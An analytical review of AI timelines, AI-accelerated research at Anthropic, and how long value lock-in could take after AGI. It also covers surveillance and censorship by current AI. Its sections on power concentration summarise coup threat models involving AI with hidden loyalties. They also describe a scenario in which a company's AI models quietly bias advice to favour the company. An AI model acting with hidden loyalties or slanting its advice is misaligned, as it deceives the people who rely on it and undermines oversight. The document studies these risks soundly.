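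In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding matters more to a forecaster than the present speed, but outsiders can't check it.

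Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its progress. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The report's central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.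 It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones.

On the same day, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder, a less advanced milestone, had been January 2030.

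They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and then tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
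| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on data from one company, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The full model had also just failed a test. November's figure was a 1.7-fold acceleration, and in August even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that by November. Its developers could not establish which assumption was wrong. Discarding the runs that missed November's figure does not fix the model, because a run can match one observation by luck and still be wrong about the following year.

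### The case for later dates

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is probably decades away. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland disagree largely about how to interpret benchmarks. Someone who thinks benchmarks leave out much of what a worker does can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take a long time. Erdil has also argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers. A company that automated all its researchers could then have a million of them and too few chips to run their experiments.

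Ord made a related case in July 2026. AI has repeatedly gone from failing a benchmark to mastering it, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Companies raised computing power quickly by spending more and by redirecting existing chips to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. The text people write each year adds little to what AI has already learned from. The recent leaps came in mathematics and coding, where a system can try a problem thousands of times and check each answer. This method would be impractical for learning to run a café, because the system would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

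Ord also doubts that faster coding will speed up research as much as forecasters hope, because researchers must still decide which experiments are worth running. A reader of a later analysis by Kwa of METR worked out that if half of a team's time goes to work other than coding, and that work can't go any faster, even instant coding can at most double the team's output.

METR's assessment partly answers this objection, because the capabilities index measures the models that the research produces, so a bottleneck in research would have slowed the index's rise too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides similar evidence from a smaller experiment. Researchers spent eight hours making a training program run faster, using either an older or a newer Anthropic model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold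 speed-up. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, and it did not test the separate skill of choosing what to research.

Neither finding resolves Erdil's objection to benchmarks, since both concern well-specified work. They also don't show that acceleration will continue once companies can no longer expand their computing power so quickly. But they make it harder to argue that AI can't yet contribute much to its own improvement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two camps, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That estimate seems easier to defend than the AI Futures Project's forecast, which relies heavily on a few months of data from one developer. It is also compatible with Ord's range, since he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

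### Which forecasters have done better

Epoch AI's review of a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, offers a rare direct comparison. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good:

| Benchmark | Score when they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
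| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

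This is weak evidence about Erdil's view. Half the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% of them expected it by 2040, so most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s, and few can have thought it was several decades away. A forecaster who did think so might have predicted the same benchmark scores, since the dispute is about what those scores imply.

Revenue is a better test of that dispute, because customers pay for AI they find useful. The forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI, but their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was only $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, almost twice as much. This counts against the idea that benchmark gains have little practical value, though a company can earn billions from AI that helps programmers long before it can replace them.

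Events in 2026 have contradicted forecasts on both sides. Acceleration at Anthropic came sooner than even Kokotajlo's model had allowed, while the time horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google were far shorter than the benchmark trend suggested. The two results are compatible if AI is improving quickly at the parts of research that a computer can check and more slowly at the rest. In that case, the date of AGI depends on how much of the remaining work developers can turn into problems with checkable answers, which none of these models measures.

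## How long lock-in would take after AGI

When AGI arrives, every government will still depend on human soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. Anyone who wanted to lock in a society's values permanently would need AI systems they could trust with power, and enough of these systems and robots to replace those people. They would also need a large enough lead over other countries that none could stop them, unless those countries agreed to the plan. Published arguments imply that meeting these conditions would take anywhere from a few years to several decades after AGI.

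Some of that time would go on research, which AI could speed up. The rest would go on building machines, putting them to work and winning political fights, which may take as long as ever. Suppose the research would need 50 years at today's pace, AI makes it ten times as fast, and the practical work then takes 5 years:

interval = 50 ÷ 10 + 5 = 10 years

If the practical work takes 25 years instead, the interval is 30 years, and making research a hundred times as fast would cut it only to 25.5. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how two people could agree about AI's effect on science and still disagree by decades about how long lock-in would take.

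### A century of progress in a decade

The case for a short interval between AGI and lock-in starts from how fast research effort could grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human research effort grows about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so developers could run about 25 times as many copies each year. These copies add little to research while AI can't do researchers' work. But once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort will grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

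They calculate that a century of technological progress, at recent rates, would fit into ten years if total research effort rose about 600-fold, which means almost doubling every year. That figure allows for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, companies can't make training runs any larger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year:

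5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million

To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a margin of about a thousandfold. At one point they give ten billion for the conservative scenario, which doesn't match their inputs, but the argument works with the smaller number. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

More thinking can't shorten a ten-year trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. This is a good reply about technology in general, but lock-in requires particular technologies. A regime that needs robots to control the streets can't use advances in mathematics instead. But making AI reliably loyal is largely a software problem,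 and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect software to advance fastest.

Politics would not speed up to match technological progress. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the problem by describing the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The paper also gives the reverse case, in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts, legislatures and voters would have much less time to notice that someone was gathering power, and to object.

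### How a small group could take power

Even a dictator today needs many willing helpers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and any of them could have quit. An AI workforce would remove that check on power, and would most help whoever had the best systems.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers the most abrupt version of this danger. They argue that a coup would be easier if AI workers were loyal only to an institution's leaders, if AI systems had hidden loyalties, or if a few people had sole access to the most powerful systems. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that even established democracies would be at risk. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development.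 Such AI might still be bad at many ordinary jobs, so the danger could come before AGI in the strict sense.

Hadshar describes a slower path in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025). In this invented scenario, a US company called Apex AI builds an AI in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists. Its rivals, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council, and Apex obtains three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, but the proposal is dropped after the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology and quietly favour the company, predict disaster. By 2035 the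 US economy has tripled while others have stagnated. Executives at the merged companies could seize the council and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't bother because their AI systems already steer every major decision.

Hadshar calls the scenario "very stylised", and it assumes extremely fast economic growth, about 20% a year if the tripling takes six years. The scenario also stops well short of lock-in. In 2035 the executives are still mortal and may fall out with one another, and other states still have armies. Hadshar similarly argues that because no single institution makes all the important decisions today, there may be "a long path" from seizing one in a coup to controlling everything. The six years are therefore better read as a guess at how quickly power might become concentrated than as an estimate of how long lock-in would take.

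### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transformation. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread gradually, as electricity did, though they compare its likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution. In a keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan divided the process into four stages. Developers improve AI's capabilities, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations and laws adapt. He said the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering.

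His main example is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced it with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they realised that electricity could go wherever they needed it, and rearranged the building around the assembly line. This took 40 years and also required new ways of training and hiring workers.

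This view is compatible with fast progress in the laboratory. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They distinguish a product's release from its use, noting that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Narayanan also claimed in his keynote that AI seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science. Two months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That result is evidence against his view of AI's creativity, but it is only weak evidence about how quickly institutions such as government ministries can reorganise.

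A would-be ruler could skip much of this process. Lock-in requires only the army, the police and the administration to adopt AI, not farms and hospitals, and an autocrat can waive the liability rules that make hospitals cautious. But governments can be slow adopters too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

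Reliability is a more serious obstacle. Narayanan points out that an AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on seven tasks in ten, in which case its owner can safely give it those seven, or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an AI agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes situations. An automated police force would need all three, and a ruler could not safely dismiss human officers if the automated ones unpredictably disobeyed even one order in a hundred.

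Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement (building better versions of itself). The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is a step in that direction. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but argues that the hardest limits lie outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, need clinical trials that often last 10 to 15 years. This example is less relevant to lock-in, because a regime run by AI systems would not need a cure for ageing. His argument about organisations is stronger, and even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply from 2026, grants that adoption can be slow where safety is at stake.

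### Factories, rivals and resistance

Even AI that can do all office work would need robots to patrol a border. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", though they expect rapid improvement. People would have to build the first capable robots, so production would start slowly. After that, robots could build factories that make more robots, and output might double every few years or even every few months. Increasing a robot force a thousandfold takes ten doublings, or 20 years if each takes two years and 5 years if each takes six months. Energy supply would not limit this growth soon, since humans produce only about 0.01% as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. The speed of the first few doublings is much harder to predict.

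Rival states may be a bigger obstacle for a would-be world ruler than production. If AI delivers a century of progress in a decade, a country six months ahead of its rivals has a lead worth about five years of ordinary progress. That lead would be very useful in a war, but it is far smaller than the lead of several centuries that Karnofsky thought might end competition. At that pace, a 300-year lead would require rivals to be 30 years behind. A smaller lead might be enough, but a tenfold speed-up doesn't by itself give anyone control of the world.

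A small lead could grow if progress kept accelerating. If two countries follow the same path six months apart and output doubles every year, the leader always produces about 1.4 times as much as the other. If instead the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader still produces 1.4 times as much after 12 months, but twice as much after 18 months and nearly five times as much after 22½. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI would improve its own software in this accelerating way. If the feedback from AI improving its own software is weak, as Hadshar also considers possible, laggards can catch up and no developer keeps a large lead.

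The strongest states might instead agree on a settlement. Finnveden and colleagues consider reaching agreement a much larger obstacle than the cost of stability, but they suggest that AI could help. States that distrust one another could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. Each side would have to verify that the other's armed forces obeyed the agreement, and nobody can yet determine an AI system's goals well enough to do that.

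Hadshar also expects voters, the press, civil society and most of today's powerful people to resist, since nearly all of them would lose from extreme concentration of power. Plotters might hesitate too, for fear that a misaligned AI would turn on them. But people can resist only if they can tell what is happening, and in the Apex scenario they can't, because their news and advice come through AI systems that the executives control. A longer interval between AGI and lock-in would give opponents more chances to prevent it. For example, ten years would include two or three US presidential elections, while thirty would include seven or eight.

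### Gradual stabilisation

Finnveden and colleagues describe a gradual route to lock-in, in which a regime could begin before everything is in place, much earlier than the discussion so far assumes. At first it would need only a few decades of security, which would give it time to learn how to build more stable AI and to decide which values to preserve.

Rulers who cared nothing for the distant future might take the same path. If AGI made wars and shifts of power ten times as frequent, the next 40 years would bring as many of them as 400 years do now. A ruler who only wanted to die peacefully in office would then have to make the state far more stable than today's states. Much of that work would need doing only once, such as setting up a system for constantly checking the AI that runs the government. Keeping the regime stable for another thousand years might then take little more work, though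 Finnveden and colleagues allow that it could become harder in other ways.

A hypothetical example shows how hard it would be to date such a lock-in. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of falling in each of its first 30 years. It then cuts the annual risk by a factor of 20 for the next 300 years, by another factor of 20 for the next 3,000, and so on.

| Length of stage | Annual risk of falling | Chance of surviving the stage | Chance of lasting indefinitely, as the stage begins |
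|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1% | 74% | 55% |
| 300 years | 0.05% | 86% | 74% |
| 3,000 years | 0.0025% | 93% | 86% |
| 30,000 years | 0.000125% | 96% | 93% |

Lock-in would occur in about year 24 if it means that the regime has a 70% chance of lasting indefinitely, or in about year 2,100 if the threshold is 90%. Nothing dramatic need happen in either year. The example also shows how hard it is to achieve lock-in gradually. If the regime cut its annual risk only to a tenth of its previous level at each stage, it would have a 74% chance of surviving any given stage, but only about a one in six chance of surviving the first six, which cover about three million years.

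A forecaster who accepts the gradual route should therefore estimate when somebody could first secure a few decades of rule and keep improving from there. That might come much sooner after AGI than the ability to build an institution that lasts a million years.

MacAskill goes further in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, arguing that early choices could shape the very long run without any decisive event. He sees no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of persistence. For example, whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after AGI might make the long-run future better or worse, even if that country's system of government later changes beyond recognition. A country might also lock in its own constitution but not affect the rest of the world until it became dominant generations later. Or people might become able to choose the values of their children and of new AI systems,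 and use that ability to pass on the moral opinions of the day. Each generation would then find it harder to disagree with the last, even without a dictator.

He assumes that once AGI drives explosive progress, the relevant technologies will arrive over "years or decades". His personal estimate is that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. Much of what he describes would fall short of lock-in because it would not confine every powerful actor to a narrow set of values. But if he is right, choices made in the first years after AGI could matter for a very long time, even if full lock-in took another century.

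### When lock-in could become feasible

If lock-in becomes feasible a fixed number of years after AGI, its forecast has the same probabilities as the AGI forecast, with every date later by that number of years. A 40% chance of AGI by 2050 becomes a 40% chance that lock-in is feasible by 2060 if the interval is 10 years, or by 2080 if it is 30.

| AGI forecast | Feasible, 10-year interval | Feasible, 30-year interval |
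|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters: 50% by 2033 | 50% by 2043 | 50% by 2063 |
| AI researchers, every task: 50% by 2047 | 50% by 2057 | 50% by 2077 |
| LEAP experts: 40% by 2050 | 40% by 2060 | 40% by 2080 |
| Adamczewski's combined forecast: 50% by 2073 | 50% by 2083 | 50% by 2103 |
| AI researchers, every occupation: 50% by 2116 | 50% by 2126 | 50% by 2146 |

Whether the median date for lock-in falls within this century depends more on the date of AGI than on the interval between AGI and lock-in. Using a 30-year interval instead of a 10-year one moves the median past 2100 only if the median date for AGI is between 2070 and 2090, which is true of just one forecast in the table. With either interval, one of the researchers' two AGI dates puts the median before 2100 and the other puts it after.

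The same is broadly true of probabilities. For lock-in to be feasible by 2100, AGI must arrive by 2090 with a 10-year interval and by 2070 with a 30-year one. LEAP's experts gave AGI about a 60% chance of arriving by 2065 and 80% by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 74% by 2090 and 63% by 2070, so the longer interval lowers the chance by only 11 percentage points. The interval matters much more for an earlier deadline. The chance that lock-in is feasible by 2060 is 40% with a 10-year interval but below 20% with a 30-year one, which requires AGI by 2030.

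The table's early AGI dates fit best with its short intervals, since automated AI research could bring about both. Someone who expects AGI by 2033 therefore has more reason to accept a 10-year interval, which gives 2043, than someone who expects AGI in the 2070s. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so an interval that starts from its dates must also include the time needed to develop capable robots.

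Even on the slow view of adoption, the transformation comes before 2100. Narayanan agrees that AGI has already arrived in one sense, because existing models could do much valuable work if organisations adapted to them, and he expects that adaptation to take a couple of decades. Counting from 2026, that would be the mid-2040s, close to the 2043 date implied by a 2033 median and a 10-year interval. He thinks people can stay in control of AI throughout those decades, though he expects this to take hard political work.

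## What AI already does for regimes

Governments can use AI against their opponents without AGI. Police already use facial recognition, and some states build chatbots that favour the official line. If these tools keep a ruler in office for another ten or twenty years, that ruler may still be in power when AGI arrives. Such regime entrenchment would not be lock-in, but it would affect who gets the first chance to attempt lock-in.

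### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most thorough measurements come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The economists matched the contract records to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

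The economists first tested whether unrest leads local governments to buy AI, following each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it. They also bought more surveillance cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

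It is harder to test whether AI reduces unrest. Police buy it where they have had trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but which no government controls. From 18 weather measures, an algorithm chose the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The economists then checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect in prefectures that already owned more AI. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, they estimated that

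effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI stock

The effect was 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation higher. When the stock included both AI and cameras, the same increase reduced the effect by more than half, from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Neither did the AI that public banks, hospitals and schools bought, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments that like new technology.

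The weather is effectively random, but the amount of AI each prefecture owned was not. The estimate of a one-quarter reduction also only narrowly passes the usual statistical tests. The outcome measured is local unrest within a three-month period, which is far less serious than the fall of a government. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

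*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches a similar result with finer data. The study used image recognition to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and may have pushed some of them a little further away. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. However, the city-level result is a correlation, and a city that buys facial recognition may also be repressing protest in other ways.

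### Exports to other governments

Repression in China has also helped its AI companies sell abroad. *AI-tocracy* found that companies produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, in the two years after winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 1,636 surveillance-AI deals made between 2008 and 2021. China had the most export deals, with 250, and the United States had 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. There was no such pattern for mature democracies, or for trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics.

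The buyers made these purchases while their political institutions were getting worse. The timing doesn't establish that the technology caused the decline, since a government that is dismantling its courts may buy cameras as part of the same effort. Sales records also don't show how the buyers used the equipment.

Feldstein and Joshi report in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They think AI is a big part of the reason, because it lets security forces search messages, bank records and location data quickly, and its falling price has brought this within reach of poorer states. But the score also reflects internet shutdowns and disinformation, which don't require AI, so we can't tell from the increase how much AI contributed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues more cautiously that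 AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance but does not create authoritarian practices.

General-purpose chatbots can reduce the labour too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users also asked it to write promotional material about sending the tool's results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad.

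### Censorship and propaganda

A chatbot can censor by leaving facts out of an answer that otherwise looks complete. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on politically sensitive questions. The model rarely refused to answer, but more often left out factual or critical language, and it sometimes added phrases that matched official propaganda. Omissions are harder to notice than refusals, because users would have to know the subject already.

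*Position* (2026), which argues that alignment research is unintentionally giving censors useful tools, cites reports that Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, like China, are trying to control what models produce. A state may also influence models it doesn't control. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, describes research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in the text used to train multilingual models. Further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

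These studies measure what models write, but they don't test whether reading it makes people more loyal or helps the government last longer.

### Which causes of failure AI affects

Present AI mainly affects one of the historical causes of regime collapse, popular revolt, because it helps police find dissidents and organisers. It also slightly reduces a regime's dependence on people who might refuse orders. Chinese police departments needed fewer new recruits after buying AI, but they still needed officers to study the results and make arrests. AI might also make the remaining staff more obedient. Nagawa (2026) warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that autocrats could use it to identify and remove officials who deliberately work slowly, leak documents or refuse to cooperate. But an official who is afraid to leak a document may still stand aside during a revolution, and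 no study cited here measures whether AI makes soldiers more willing to fire on a crowd.

Succession remains a problem, because no existing AI system can take over from a dead dictator. Splits within the elite also remain a problem. A ruler can use surveillance to watch ministers and generals, but the security chief who runs the system can use it to plot against the ruler. Foreign rivals can buy or build AI too, so AI protects a regime from them only if the regime has better AI or uses it better.

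A rough calculation shows how much this limits the benefit. Of the long-serving autocrats in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, revolts removed 24% and coups 10%. Suppose that such a ruler faces a constant risk of losing office and could expect ten more years in power. If AI halved the risk of revolt and changed nothing else, the total risk would fall by 12%, and the ruler could expect

10 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 11.4 years

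If AI prevented every revolt and coup, a ruler would typically stay in power for about 15 years (10 ÷ 0.66). That is a considerable gain for one ruler, but death and the other causes of departure would still end the rule within a normal lifetime.

### How AI can weaken a regime

AI can also cause problems for a regime. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a "calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging someone as a risk. A low threshold leads police to punish many harmless people, who may then turn against the government, while a high one lets real opponents escape notice.

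The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Imagine a country with 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 are organising against the government:

| Threshold | Organisers found | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (finds 90% of organisers, wrongly flags 1% of others) | 9,000 | 1,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| High (finds 50% of organisers, wrongly flags 0.01% of others) | 5,000 | 5,000 | About 10,000 |

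Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly argue that better engineering can't remove this dilemma, but better AI could make it much less severe. A system that found 90% of organisers and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of other people would improve on both rows of the table.

The problems they attribute to human behaviour are harder to fix with better software. Citizens wear masks, use coded language and move from public posts to private chats, all of which make the data worse. China's central government judges local officials on how well they maintain stability, which gives them a reason to manipulate the figures they report. It can therefore have more data than ever and still be misinformed. Censored chatbots might add to the problem if officials rely on them for advice, because a model that leaves out criticism of the government would also hide the government's failures from them.

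Years of buying facial recognition did not prevent nationwide protests in China in November 2022. After nearly three years of strict covid controls, people across the country demonstrated with blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the controls, though economic strain had also pushed it in that direction. The protests helped change a policy, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

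In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters who organised through social media forced their leaders from office, and in Hungary voters removed a powerful incumbent after opponents exposed corruption and found ways around state-controlled media. Feldstein and Joshi present these cases as evidence that the technologies regimes use can also help their opponents. But the cases are better evidence about smartphones and social media than about AI. An opposition movement can use a chatbot to translate leaflets or search leaked accounts, but it can't easily obtain a national database of faces.

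### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed experts about how AI will shift power by 2035. Brandt and Segal (2026), in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses, 237 complete, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. CFR invited its own members and those of an international network of foreign-policy institutes. Of the roughly 230 people who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Brandt and Segal don't claim the sample is representative.

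Respondents used a slider to show how many actors they thought would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, from two or three at one end to dozens at the other. 46% expected this ability to be concentrated and 54% expected it to become widespread, with only 10% choosing a position near the middle. The share expecting concentration fell with age, from 61% of those aged 35 to 49 to 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those 65 or older. Among all respondents under 65, 57% expected concentration, so the small overall majority expecting wider access depends on the oldest group.

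The experts agreed more about companies and governments. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal report that 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70% thought leading AI companies would gain the most. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI.

The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, also asked where this failure to keep pace was most likely to cause social or political instability. The choices included democratic backsliding driven by AI-enabled surveillance or disinformation, and regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain control of the bodies meant to regulate them. Brandt and Segal name both among the top concerns, along with job losses, but their written accounts give no percentages for them. The question asked people to compare sources of instability, so the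 answers don't measure how likely democracies are to decline.

The survey had no question about lock-in, and its answers about concentration don't clearly show whether lock-in is more or less likely. If only two or three actors can build the best AI, a single winner may be more likely, but the actors may also keep one another in check. If dozens can build it, more governments could use it to entrench themselves at home, but each would find it harder to dominate the world.

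### Chatbots that narrow beliefs by accident

The range of people's beliefs might also narrow without any government wanting it to. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again from what those people write. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent. This is a much weaker condition than value lock-in because it need not involve the world's most powerful actors or last for any particular length of time.

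Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user regularly receives a new piece of noisy evidence. The AI combines the users' beliefs and tells everyone the result. Users treat this as independent information, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, and so they count the same evidence twice. If λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the AI, the group never settles on the true value when

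(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.09, the left side is 0.81. Each echo of an old opinion is weaker than the last, and new evidence eventually corrects the group. With both trust levels at 0.11, the left side is 1.21, and each echo is stronger than the last. Confidence in the old opinions then multiplies while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of whatever it believed early on.

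Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each individual opinion less as a group gets larger, so this threshold may be harder to cross with millions of users than it looks. The result also doesn't show how wrong the group will be. The users' early evidence is noisy but unbiased, so the average of many first impressions might be close to the truth.

The researchers also ran simulations in which a small OpenAI model played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from an online debating forum, and one was whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority saw everyone's opinion on a topic and announced a summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and the same model played every part. The simulated people also received no new evidence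 about the topic that might have changed a real person's mind.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety among those related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could examine. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, they found signs on all six of their measures that updates reduced variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

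The finding about updates is more interesting because each new version had learned from more recent human writing. But an update also changes what a model is good at, which changes what people use it for. A user can switch from discussing religion to asking for help with code without changing their religious beliefs. The researchers say they aren't sure why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments. So far they have argued that beliefs could narrow in this way and found some early signs consistent with it, but they haven't shown that anyone's values changed.

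### Why a stable decade can't show permanence

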